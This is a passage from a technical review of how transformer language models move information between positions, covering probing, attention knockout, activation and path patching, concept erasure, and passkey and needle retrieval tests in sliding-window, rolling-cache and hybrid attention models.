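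"Present" therefore has to mean that a particular kind of probe can read the passkey with a particular number of prompts. The passkey is strictly absent from a cell only if no path connects it to that cell. In other cells, accuracy can rise because attention brought the passkey from another position, or because a layer made faint information at the same position easier to read.

Besides the gain in accuracy from one layer to the next, Kunz and Kuhlmann measure what a layer adds when the probe can also see the layer before:

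$$\mathrm{Acc}\big([h^{(l)};h^{(l-1)}]\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(h^{(l-1)}\big).$$

The brackets mean that the probe receives both states side by side, so new information in a layer still counts as a gain even if the layer discards something old. On average across the seven BERT models, the first three layers accounted for about 67% of the total gain for a word's grammatical parent.

This measure needs care on a passkey map because it doubles the number of dimensions, which makes overfitting worse. The difference between two accuracies near 0.5 can also have a standard error of about two percentage points, even with 1,200 test prompts. Kunz and Kuhlmann set negative gains to zero before converting them to shares, so chance fluctuations at an empty block would still produce shares that add up to 100%. The shares are therefore only worth calculating for blocks where the passkey has already passed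 the other checks.

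## Telling relayed information from information fetched directly

A probe map can pass every control without showing how the information reached a block. Under full attention, a block that holds the passkey could have read it directly from block 6 or from any block in between.

### Three explanations for the same map

Two full-attention models that copy perfectly could have identical probe maps even if one relays the passkey and the other fetches it directly. In model A, which relays, each block collects the passkey from up to 4 blocks back in every layer. In model B, heads fetch the passkey only from block 6, and their range grows with depth, from 4 blocks in layer 1 to 8 in layer 2 and so on. In both models, the passkey is decodable in blocks 6 to $6+4l$ after layer $l$. A model with both kinds of heads could produce the same map.

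Chen and colleagues favour the mixed explanation, in which heads retrieve the passkey from its original location and also "attend to and aggregate information from neighboring positions". They may well be right, but model B would have produced the same probe map. Model B is also plausible, since BERT's most important attention edges grew longer from layer to layer in Hao and colleagues' single-sentence task.

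### What a sliding window settles

In Chen and colleagues' sliding-window runs, block 14 is the last block that can attend directly to block 6. Later blocks can't attend to it directly in any layer, so if a probe at block 15 or beyond beats its controls, the passkey was relayed through the blocks in between. The attention mask is enough to show this without an intervention. In a hybrid model, this inference holds only below the first full-attention or recurrent layer.

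The mask also limits where the relay positions can be. Since no hop covers more than eight blocks, every route from block 6 to block 63 must stop somewhere in blocks 20 to 27, or in any other run of eight consecutive blocks along the way. If a researcher prevents all later blocks from attending to blocks 20 to 27 in every layer, the probe's accuracy must fall to chance from block 28 onwards, unless there is a mistake in the code.

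Information can be relayed to the last block without the output using it, and a sliding-window result doesn't show what the same weights do under full attention. Chen and colleagues' first sliding-window run used Qwen2-7B's original weights, so it amounts to removing every long-range connection from a full-attention model. The probe's accuracy of 0.48 in the last cell, if it holds up on separate prompts, suggests that the original heads can collect the passkey from intermediate positions. But accuracy was 1.00 with those connections in place, so either direct fetches normally contribute or the unfamiliar mask disrupted the model. Finding out how a full-attention model normally moves the passkey requires intervening in it.

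### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. To stop position $r$ from attending to an earlier position $c$ in layer $l$, one sets the corresponding entry of the attention mask to

$$M^{(l,h)}_{rc} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h,$$

which makes the attention weight zero after the softmax. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes correctly with "Apple", and blocked the last position's attention to the subject in a moving window of layers. The window covered nine of GPT-2's 48 layers or five of GPT-J's 28. In the middle-to-upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

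A knockout measures whether the answer depends on information that moves directly between two positions in the chosen layers. Blocking only one layer is usually too weak a test. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, blocks a window of layers because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual stream. Even a window doesn't block information that moved between the positions in earlier layers. Removing a route completely requires blocking it in every layer, and a moving window then helps locate the layers that matter.

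Blocking some positions also changes the attention to all the others. If $B$ is the set of blocked positions, the weight on each remaining position $k$ becomes

$$A'_k = \frac{A_k}{1-\sum_{j\in B}A_j}.$$

Blocking some positions makes a head's other attention weights grow, as *WISH* (2026) derives for models that process images and text. The other weights grow by about 2% if the blocked positions had 2% of the head's weight, and they double if the blocked positions had half. Blocking an attention sink can therefore disturb a head badly even if the sink held no information about the label. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes an ablation that blocks everything except the first and current tokens, to keep the model working fairly normally.

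*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) controls for such side effects by blocking other kinds of connections in the same layers. For the passkey, the control could block an equally long stretch of filler, ideally one that receives about as much attention as the passkey, so that the remaining attention weights grow by about the same factor. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) adds that the effect of a knockout depends on the prompt region and layer window chosen, so a result from one window is weak evidence about the others.

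### Replacing states

Activation patching intervenes on what a position contains instead of on who can read it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed a version called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It takes three runs:

1. The clean run processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves every state.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer answers "Seattle".
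3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but puts back the clean state at one position and layer.

The indirect effect of that state is

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points.

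The indirect effect measures whether restoring one state is enough to recover the answer, not how the information reached that state or which positions it passed through on the way to the output. Geva and colleagues likewise say that causal tracing finds where information is located, while knockout finds where it moves.

Later work found causal tracing less dependable than the original results suggested. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) recalculated the average effects and reports a less stable pattern. Meng and colleagues had also frozen the MLPs or the attention layers in their corrupted state to see which the effect depended on, and concluded that the middle-layer MLPs were essential. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) argues that this freezing doesn't suppress attention enough. In its experiments, which blocked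 each module's output directly, early attention layers contributed more than MLPs at the subject's last token in Qwen-based models. A route for information found in GPT-2 may therefore not exist in Qwen2-7B.

For a passkey, the replacement state can come from a run on the same prompt with "banana" instead of "apple", so noise isn't needed. The second prompt determines what the patch measures. For example, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the letter of the correct option or its content in multiple-choice questions, and each swap tests for a different kind of information.

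### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch also affects every later position that reads the patched one. If a "banana" state in block 30 changes the answer, the last position may have read block 30 directly or read block 50, which had read block 30. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that path patching can distinguish direct from indirect connections, while ordinary patching cannot. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in a study of GPT-2 small, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalised it to any set of paths through a network.

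To test only the connection from block 30 to the last position, one would

1. run the model on the "banana" prompt and save the keys and values in block 30,
2. run it on the "apple" prompt, letting the last position see the "banana" keys and values in block 30 while every other position sees the "apple" ones, and
3. check whether the last position now holds or outputs "banana".

The blocks after block 30 received no information about "banana", so any effect on the output came through the direct connection from block 30. Patching two paths at once, as *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) does, can test whether this connection and a longer route through block 50 have a joint effect.

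### Erasing the passkey from a state

Another approach removes the information the probe was using and leaves the rest of the state alone. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this method, called amnesic probing, in 2021. It trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe relies on, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. The model then continues from the altered state, and the researcher measures how much its behaviour changes.

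LEACE, a method from 2023, does the erasure in one step, with a formula for the smallest average change that works. A linear probe can't do better than a constant guess if the average state is the same for every label:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid y] = \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{for every label } y.$$

The averages for the six fruits differ along at most five directions, so LEACE needs to change at most five of Qwen2-7B's 3,584 dimensions.

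If erasing the passkey from block 30 makes it undecodable in the last block, it was travelling through block 30. Under full attention, block 30 can read the passkey again from block 6 in the next layer, so the erasure has to happen after every layer. A nonlinear trace of the passkey may also survive the erasure. The deleted directions may have held other information that the model needs, so the control should delete five other directions with similar variance.

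### A source, a relay position and a target

These interventions are more informative in combination. Here the passkey is the source, a position in the middle of the text is the suspected relay, and the last position is the target. The researcher blocks the target's attention to the source in every layer, then to the relay, then to both. In a further test, the researcher leaves attention intact and replaces the relay's states with those from a "banana" prompt.

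The table gives the expected results, where "falls" means that the target no longer holds the passkey.

| How the passkey reaches the target | Block source to target | Block relay to target | Block both | Put "banana" at the relay position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fetch | falls | no change | falls | stays "apple" |
| Relay through this position | no change | falls | falls | becomes "banana" |
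| Either route is enough | no change | no change | falls | could be either |
| Relay through this position and then a later one | no change | no change | no change | becomes "banana" |
| Relay through other positions only | no change | no change | no change | stays "apple" |
| Direct fetch, but the relay position holds directions to the source | falls | falls | falls | stays "apple" |

The last row resembles an induction head, which uses copied information to determine where to attend. Blocking alone can make such a position look like part of the passkey's route. The swap shows that it isn't, because the passkey is in the same place in both prompts and only the fruit differs.

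If $E$ is the loss of accuracy from a cut, the three cuts can be summarised as

$$\Delta = E_{\text{both}} - E_{\text{source}} - E_{\text{relay}}.$$

If accuracy is 1.00 before the cuts and 1/6 after a complete loss, $\Delta$ is 0.83 when either route is enough, 0 for a pure relay or direct fetch, and −0.83 when the target needs both connections. Real results will be less clear-cut, and accuracy can't stay below chance, so it is better to calculate $\Delta$ from the scores the model gives each fruit.

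The researcher can measure the outcome by a probe's reading at the target or by the model's answer. The probe shows which route the information took, and the answer shows whether the output depended on that route. After a cut, the researcher should also fit a new probe, since the old one may fail merely because the cut has shifted all the states. For the swap, the researcher should use the old probe, because the swap tests whether "banana" now appears in the usual format.

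The source also needs a careful definition. Chen and colleagues' prompt names the passkey twice: "The pass key is apple. Remember it. apple is the pass key." Blocking only the first mention would leave the second available, and the words around both may hold copies of the passkey. Whether a copy one token away counts as the source or as a relay depends on the research question. For long-range transport, it makes sense to treat the whole passage as the source.

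The swap should cover every layer, because otherwise the relay position could read "apple" again from the source. It also matters which fruit the model switches to. If the swap only damaged the model and errors were spread evenly over the five other fruits, a fifth of the changed answers would be "banana", or 6% of all answers if 30% changed. Another control uses states from a prompt with the same fruit but different filler, to measure the damage a transplant does by itself.

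### A relay for confidence ratings

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran most of these tests in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They showed Gemma 3 27B a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence. The suspected relay position was the newline right after the answer, and the target was the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. The information that moves is an assessment of the answer rather than a copy of its words.

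With a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, they blocked attention in windows of 12 layers:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colon to question and answer | about 10% | none above the control |
| Colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% | – |
| Colon to newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

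This is the pattern expected from a relay. The windows overlap, so the order of the last two peaks is only approximate, but patching single layers gave the same order. The effect is modest. Almost 80% of ratings stayed the same without the connection to the newline, and the change exceeded the control by only about 11 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues consider this route dominant, but not exclusive.

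The swap supports their interpretation. When they replaced the newline's state with one from a question where the model was either more confident or less confident, the rating moved towards the other question's rating. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much smaller effects. Swapping the next token's state had no comparable effect, even though probes could decode confidence there too.

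### Backup routes and relays with many positions

The same experiment nearly failed with a longer prompt, which had more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the newline and the colon. Blocking the colon's attention to the newline had no effect, but when Kumaran and colleagues blocked every later token's attention to the newline, 20% of ratings changed. The information probably reached the colon through the instructions, as in the fourth row of the table of expected results.

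They also left one route open and closed the others. Blocking all attention to the last token of the answer changed 50% of ratings, but letting only the newline read that token reduced this to 20%. This test is useful when there are many possible routes because it shows how much one can do alone.

Backup routes can also make two interventions give conflicting results. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, restoring the newline's state after corrupting the question and response recovered much of the confidence rating. Replacing that state with an average in an otherwise normal run had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues explain that the reasoning text also held information about confidence, so that information could reach the colon from there. The newline's state was enough to influence the rating but wasn't necessary for it.

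In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied a relay spread over many positions. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, about one image in a prompt that also contained five irrelevant ones. They blocked attention in layers 9 to 17 on 2,323 questions that the model got right without the extra images and wrong with them. They also counted how many of 4,118 previously correct answers became wrong under each intervention.

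| Blocked connection | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant images to the final position | 3% | 2% |
| Irrelevant images to all text | 47% | 5% |
| Irrelevant images to everything | 56% | 5% |
| Everything earlier to each image | 10% | 57% |

In these layers, the irrelevant images affect the answer mostly through the text tokens and hardly at all through direct attention from the final position. Blocking the relay improved the answers, so general damage can't easily explain the result. The last row shows how much damage a badly chosen block can do, which is why both columns are worth measuring.

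For the passkey, two attention masks would separate the routes without having to guess the relay positions. The first blocks every position after the passkey passage, except the last, from attending to the passage, which rules out relays. The second blocks only the last position from attending to the passage, which rules out a direct fetch. If the model still answers correctly under each mask, both routes work.

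That still wouldn't show which route the model relies on when both are available. Path patching can make the two routes carry different answers. The last position gets "banana" when it attends to the passkey passage, while all the other positions get "apple". If the model answers "banana", the direct fetch dominates, and if it answers "apple", the relay does. Running this at every block, with a probe in place of the model's answer, would test Chen and colleagues' explanation of the full-attention map.

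### States the model never produces

Interventions can also mislead by putting the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and all three produced states outside the natural distribution. They illustrate the problem with states that fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one state with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point at distance

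$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r$$

from the centre, outside the circle. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive and happens to produce the predicted answer, which would seem to confirm a false hypothesis.

The risk is greatest for interventions that change only part of a state, such as swapping "apple" for "banana" along the probe's directions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) discusses earlier findings that such patches can work through a dormant pathway, and follows the recommendation to patch the residual stream instead of components inside a layer. Replacing a whole state with one from a real run avoids impossible combinations within that state, but its combination with neighbouring states can still be new to the model.

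Researchers can check how unusual a patched state is. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures a patched state's distance from the average state, adjusted for how much states normally vary in each direction, and flags distances above 2 by default. Taken literally, that threshold would flag almost every state in a large model, because an ordinary state in a space of 3,584 dimensions is about $\sqrt{3{,}584} \approx 60$ from the average by this measure. The threshold should be based on the distances of unpatched states.

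Kumaran and colleagues compared their altered states with natural ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction. They report that all their interventions stayed within the natural range. Their figures support this for patching and for replacement with an average, both at 0.999. But their stronger steering, which adds a confidence direction to the state, gave 0.992 to 0.995, below the roughly 0.997 that 95% of natural pairs exceeded. A better argument is that the same interventions changed the states of the newline and the next token by similar amounts, but only those at the newline affected the rating.

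### Tracing what feeds a probe

The interventions so far start with a suspected route. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead start with the probe and work backwards, using a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which approximate an MLP's output as a sum of a few active features. Most of the remaining computation is then simple enough to trace how much each feature contributes to a chosen number. Earlier work traced contributions to the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues trace contributions to the probe's score,

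$$S = \bar{\theta}^{\top} x_l,$$

where $\bar{\theta}$ is the probe's direction and $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$. The result is a graph of the features that made a concept decodable in a particular prompt.

They compared this graph with the one for the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the graph for a toxicity probe lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but shifted the probe's score by just 0.7. So the probe was largely reading something that the next token didn't depend on.

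The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features also changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the truthfulness score, so there was no such separation. The design also favours a clean result because it selects features that contribute to one target and not the other. The number of features that belong to only one graph is better evidence that the two computations differ.

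With a passkey probe as the target, such a graph could suggest new relay positions to test. If features in block 30 receive input from block 6 and contribute to the probe in block 63, block 30 is a good candidate for the three-position experiment. But a relay that only copies may not show up, because the graph's nodes are MLP features and an edge usually adds up all the linear routes between two nodes, including those through several attention layers. If one head copies "apple" from block 6 to block 30 and another copies it on to block 63, the graph can show a single edge from block 6 to block 63, just as it would for a direct fetch. Telling the two apart would require dividing the edge's weight among the positions its routes pass through.

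## Testing for relays in sliding-window and hybrid models

The clearest tests of relaying place the source token outside the attention window, so that later tokens that need its information can't attend to it directly. Researchers have run such tests on models trained with sliding windows and on models trained with full attention but restricted to a window at test time. Results from hybrid models are harder to interpret because their global layers can attend to the source directly, so the information doesn't have to be relayed.

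### How many hops a passkey survives

Chen and colleagues adapted Qwen2-7B to several sparse masks and tested whether each version could retrieve a passkey hidden in filler text. They trained every version on this task in the same way, for 200 steps at each text length. In the sliding-window version, each layer can move information by about 2,000 tokens. This version did well on texts of up to 12,000 tokens and much worse at 16,000. In texts of 32,000 tokens, it could not retrieve passkeys from the first 16,000.

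Again, reach can't be the limit, since 28 layers cover about 57,000 tokens. Retrieving a passkey near the start of a 12,000-token text takes six hops, and retrieving one from the first half of the longest texts takes at least eight. The relay therefore broke down somewhere between six and eight hops, close to Chen and colleagues' estimate of six. That is a small part of what the mask allows, but several times further than Xiao's decay argument predicts.

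A second test sorted passkeys by the minimum number of hops they need. The passkeys were strings of random digits, spread evenly over a text of 128 blocks, with at least five test cases per block. For each number of hops $k$, Chen and colleagues worked out the set $\mathcal{B}_k$ of blocks from which information can get to the final block in at most $k$ hops. A model that relays perfectly for $k$ hops and no further would retrieve a share

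$$\hat{\alpha}_k = \frac{|\mathcal{B}_k|}{128} = \frac{8k+2}{128}$$

of all passkeys under the sliding-window mask, for $k$ up to 15. (The 2 stands for the final block and the always-visible first block.) This is 7.8% for one hop and 39% for six. The measured counterpart, $\alpha_k$, is the number of passkeys retrieved from $\mathcal{B}_k$, divided by the number of passkeys in the whole test. Chen and colleagues report that the measured values stayed close to the theoretical ones for both the sliding window and PowerAttention.

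Both quantities are cumulative, so easy one-hop passkeys still count towards the result at six hops. The increase at each hop is more informative. Each extra hop brings eight new blocks into range, so $\alpha_k$ should rise by 6.25 percentage points per hop as long as the relay works, and stop rising where it fails. The hop count is still only a minimum, because the model may take more hops than it needs.

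Under a single mask, a passkey that needs more hops is also further away, so either the hops or the distance could cause failures. Comparing masks helps separate the two. PowerAttention and the mask with evenly spaced slash tokens can both cover the 32,000-token text within six layers, and both models retrieved passkeys at that length. Distance in tokens therefore did not cause the sliding-window model's failures. At 64,000 tokens, where the slash mask needs more hops than PowerAttention, PowerAttention did better. The model with the dilated mask, which cuts off half of all positions, retrieved only about half of the passkeys at every length. Failures that follow the graph this closely are hard to explain unless the passkeys travelled by relay.

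The six-hop limit may still reflect the training more than sliding windows in general. Two hundred steps per length is few, and the sliding-window model's probe accuracy fell after training.

Performance at predicting ordinary text hardly reveals the problem. On a set of books, the full-attention model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 9.77 with 4,000 tokens of text to 9.42 with 32,000. The sliding-window model's stayed between 9.94 and 9.99, so it gained nothing from the extra text. But PowerAttention's fell only from 10.03 to 10.00, even though it could retrieve passkeys at that distance. A model that can relay a passkey may therefore still make little use of distant text when predicting the text of a book.

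### A rolling cache of 512 positions

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models relay information under a window they were never trained with. They gave five open-weight models a rolling cache of 512 positions and asked for a secret code mentioned earlier in the prompt. They counted whichever of four possible codes the model scored highest as its answer, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The prompt did not list the four codes as options.

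They compared the rolling cache with two controls. In one, the model recomputed the last 512 tokens from raw text. In the other, it read the whole prompt with its usual attention, and accuracy was nearly perfect, so the task was easy.

The offset measures how far the code lies beyond the last 512 tokens. At +1, the code is just outside them but still in the cache when the model processes the final token. All five models scored 100% at this offset, while recomputing the window gave an average of 24.4%. From +2 onwards, the final token has no direct access to the code, and accuracy varies widely between models. The table gives rolling-cache accuracy for a short definition ("The secret code is:") and a longer one ("The secret code is defined by the following identifier:"), with 100 trials per figure.

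| Model | Attention in its usual form | Short definition, +2 | Long definition, +2 | Long definition, +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | full | 32% | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | full | 47% | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | full | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | sliding window | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | hybrid | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Over 100 trials, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the smallest model's 32% isn't clearly above chance, but the other four figures in that column are.

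The relay at +2 can be very short, because the second-to-last token of the prompt can still attend to the code and the last token can read it from there. The question at the end ("Question: What is the secret code? Answer:") is about ten tokens long, so at small offsets some of its tokens have direct access to the code. Beyond about +6, the only tokens with that access come before the words "secret code" in the question, so their states can't depend on what the question asks for. This may be why Llama's accuracy falls from 79% at +2 to 56% at +10.

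The third experiment, in which the prompt defines the code by a marker that comes later, covers much longer distances, with up to 1,024 tokens of filler between the definition and the code and code offsets up to +256. At that offset, no part of the question can attend to the code, so information about it has to pass through the filler tokens. When the code had left the cache but the filler before it was shorter than the window, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. When the code had left the cache and the filler before it was at least 512 tokens long, Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models were close to chance. Mistral's 39.9% is well above the 25% expected by chance, given 1,200 trials per model across 12 combinations of distances.

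### What the rolling-cache results establish

DeLise and Cromelin distinguish three situations. In the first, the definition has left the cache but the code has not. The code's cache entries can still indicate that it is the answer, because the model computed them while the definition was visible, so the code's position is the relay position for the definition. All five models benefited from this. In the second, which they call latent information relay, the code has left the cache too, so some later state must carry it. In the third, long-range transmission, the definition is already out of range when the model reads the code.

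The evidence is weaker for the third case than for the second. In the example prompt, the code is the only unusual token among sentences about trees, roads and weather, and the other three options don't occur anywhere. A faint trace of the code could raise its score above theirs, even if the model had lost the definition completely. A stricter prompt would contain two markers with different codes, so only the definition determines which code is right. The model would then have to relay both pieces of information.

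DeLise and Cromelin stress that these results are behavioural. They did not train probes or intervene on the cached states, so the experiments don't show which states carried the code or whether a wrong answer means the information was gone.

Evicting old entries also removes the first tokens of the text, which many models use as attention sinks. DeLise and Cromelin cite earlier work in which losing these tokens destabilised models. This can't be the main problem in the first experiment, because every model scored 100% at +1, where the opening tokens are already gone. It could matter more in the third experiment, where the models process hundreds of tokens without their sinks and every new cache entry comes from a disturbed computation. Keeping the first few tokens in the cache would test this.

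Each hop through the rolling cache uses up a layer, so the reach formula still applies, even though DeLise and Cromelin compare the cache to a recurrent network. With 32 layers and a cache of 512 tokens, Mistral can't receive information from more than 16,384 tokens back unless it writes that information out as new text. The longest distance tested from definition to answer is far shorter, at about 1,800 tokens. That takes four hops, or five if the definition has to reach the code's position first. The tests therefore show relays over a few hops, but not how many more hops are possible in these models.

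Mistral's scores also appear to conflict with the result of Kannekanti and colleagues, who found that a model from the same family never retrieved a passkey from outside its window in 92 trials. Two differences between the tests may partly explain this. Choosing among four tokens is easier than producing a passkey, and the usual window is 4,096 positions, eight times the size of this cache, so the distances differ too.

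### Converting full-attention models to sliding windows

Another 2026 study, *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, did keep the sinks. It converted full-attention models without training by limiting each token's attention to the first four tokens and the most recent ones. With a window of 512, Llama 3.1 8B had the following accuracy on three tasks that require finding one fact, the "needle", in a longer text. The last column is the share of needles that would lie within the window if they were spread evenly through the text.

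| Length of text | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Share within the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 69.0% | 85.2% | 90.4% | about 50% |
| 2,000 tokens | 33.6% | 51.0% | 64.8% | about 25% |
| 4,000 tokens | 19.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% | about 12.5% |

Full attention scored at least 99.8% in all nine cases. The converted model beats the last column everywhere, but this may not be evidence of relaying, because that column assumes even spacing, which probably doesn't hold. With a window of 128 tokens, the same model scored 100% and 99.8% on tasks 2 and 3 in texts of nominally 500 tokens, where even spacing would put a quarter of the needles within the window. At 1,000 tokens, these scores dropped to 33.0% and 56.2%. It is more plausible that the needle happened to be near the end of the short texts than that a relay worked almost perfectly at one length and mostly failed at twice that length.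 Counting relays would require scoring needles inside and outside the window separately, as Chen and colleagues did with their hop counts.

The conversion clearly fails on the RULER benchmark, which uses longer texts. Llama's score fell from 98.9 to 24.5 with the 512-token window. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 98.6 to 22.7, and the 32-billion-parameter version's from 99.9 to 26.7. The larger Qwen model has more than four times as many parameters but scored only four points higher after conversion. Post-training might improve these results, but the study did not test it.

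### Global layers in hybrids

*InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report by InfiX AI, describes a hybrid model that does not need to relay information through its local layers, because its first layer and every fourth layer after that use full attention. According to the report, the input to every sliding-window layer "has already aggregated the entire prefix". This is correct in the sense that a path exists from every token in the prefix to that input, but it does not show what information the states actually hold.

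Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, studied which layers bring in distant information. They trained seven kinds of model from scratch on the same data, matching their sizes as closely as possible. One kind has full attention in every layer. The other six alternate full-attention layers with layers that need less computation, which use either a sliding window (128, 512 or 2,048 tokens) or a recurrent design (Lightning, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet). The models in the two experiments below have 18 layers and about 0.2 billion parameters, and were trained on texts of 16,000 tokens.

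The probing experiment used 10,000 prompts, each a 16,000-token text with one of eight numbers hidden in it and a question at the end asking for that number. A separate linear probe was trained for each layer to predict the number from the final token's state after that layer, with a fifth of the prompts held out for testing. Chance accuracy is 12.5%. In the hybrid models, the odd-numbered layers have full attention, counting from 0.

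| Model | Layer 8 | Layer 9 (full) | Layer 10 | Layer 11 (full) | Layer 12 | Layer 13 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 128 | 33.1% | 76.6% | 61.5% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 85.0% |
| Window 512 | 28.3% | 86.2% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 81.4% | 75.6% |
| Window 2,048 | 32.6% | 69.0% | 66.2% | 72.8% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Lightning | 23.0% | 67.0% | 64.5% | 89.1% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 13.8% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 61.7% | 53.6% | 78.2% |
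| Gated DeltaNet | 27.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 77.5% |
| Full attention throughout | 16.5% | 47.7% | 95.3% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 89.6% |

Almost all the large gains in the hybrids come at full-attention layers. Accuracy fell in all six hybrids at layers 10 and 12. The three sliding-window hybrids also pass a simple check, scoring between 11.6% and 12.4% at layer 0, where a sliding window can't yet bring in a distant number.

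The probe reads only the final position, so it shows which layers bring the number there but not whether they take it from its source or from a copy in the filler. The local layers could also have contributed near the source, for example by linking the number to the name that the question asks about. A probe map over all positions would show this.

In the restriction experiment, Qiao and colleagues limited one type of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. They then measured LongPPL, a perplexity computed only on tokens that are easier to predict with the whole document than with a short stretch of it. They used Llama 3.1 8B to select these tokens, which averaged 78 per document of about 13,000 tokens. LongPPL rose sharply in every hybrid when the full-attention layers were restricted, but barely changed when the other layers were.

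The second result was guaranteed for the sliding-window hybrids, because their windows are no longer than 2,048 tokens. It is informative only for the recurrent hybrids, whose layers could in principle remember the whole document. Qiao and colleagues restricted these layers by regularly resetting the recurrent state, so that each output depended on roughly the last 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. The resets made little difference, which suggests that the models used little long-range information from the recurrent states.

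The first result bears directly on relays because nine full-attention layers that can each look back 2,048 tokens have a combined reach of 18,432 tokens, more than the length of any document in the test. The models therefore still had a path for relaying distant information, but they could not use it to make up for the lost direct fetches. Missing sinks can't be the reason, since every attention head in these models has a built-in sink that doesn't depend on the first token. However, the models had never trained under this restriction, and LongPPL can increase even when some information gets through.

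Keeping some full-attention layers doesn't guarantee good retrieval either. Chen and colleagues did so for their RULER tests, but their sliding-window model's score on needle tasks still fell from 91.8 at 4,000 tokens to 44.9 at 32,000, where the original model scored 91.4. InfiX AI found that replacing three in four full-attention layers with sliding windows lowered performance until it gave the sliding-window layers more capacity. The local layers in a hybrid evidently matter too, even if they don't carry information over long distances.

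### Shorter windows and long-term memory

The length of the window during training affects what the other layers learn. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained hybrids called SWAX, which alternate sliding-window layers with recurrent xLSTM layers and have no full attention. The main models have 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 150 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,000. They differ only in window length, which ranges from 128 to 2,048 tokens.

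The hybrid with the shortest window had the best average score on RULER's needle tasks, 16 points above the one with the longest. On single-needle tasks at 131,000 tokens, models with short windows found about 30% of the needles, while the model with the 2,048-token window found almost none. Cabannes and colleagues think that a long window covers most of what the model needs during training, so the recurrent layers learn to retain information better when the window is short.

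They then trained a model that switched at random between windows of 128 and 2,048 tokens and used only the longer one for the last 10% of training. In tests with a 2,048-token window, it retrieved needles about as well as the model with a fixed window of 128, and far better than the model that had always used 2,048. This model and the one that had always used 2,048 had the same architecture, data and test window, so the difference between them must come from training.

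This is good evidence that training with sliding windows can create long-range memory, but the memory is in recurrent layers, which don't need relays. The comparison model with only sliding-window layers did poorly on long texts. With 24 layers and a window of 128, it can carry information no further than 3,048 tokens, so it could not succeed on most of the lengths tested.

Cabannes and colleagues found that longer windows also reduced needle retrieval in hybrids with full attention, and Qiao and colleagues traced this to retrieval heads, the attention heads that fetch distant facts. In one of their training runs with 2,048-token windows, the main retrieval head received almost no useful training signal for the first 1,500 steps. They call this effect "Large-Window Laziness" and found that the gap between architectures shrinks with more training. The effect concerns how models learn to fetch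 facts directly, so a short window may teach a hybrid to use its global layers instead of relaying information.

Whether short windows work better can depend on whether the model has been trained on long texts. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained hybrids on texts of 4,000 tokens and then on texts of 32,000. Models with short windows did better on long texts before the second stage, but models whose windows had been enlarged did better after it.

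### Why some models relay better than others

Mistral and Glimmer stand out in the rolling-cache tests, and both use sliding windows in their published designs. DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with windows may have taught them to relay information, but note that the models also differ in size, data and precision.
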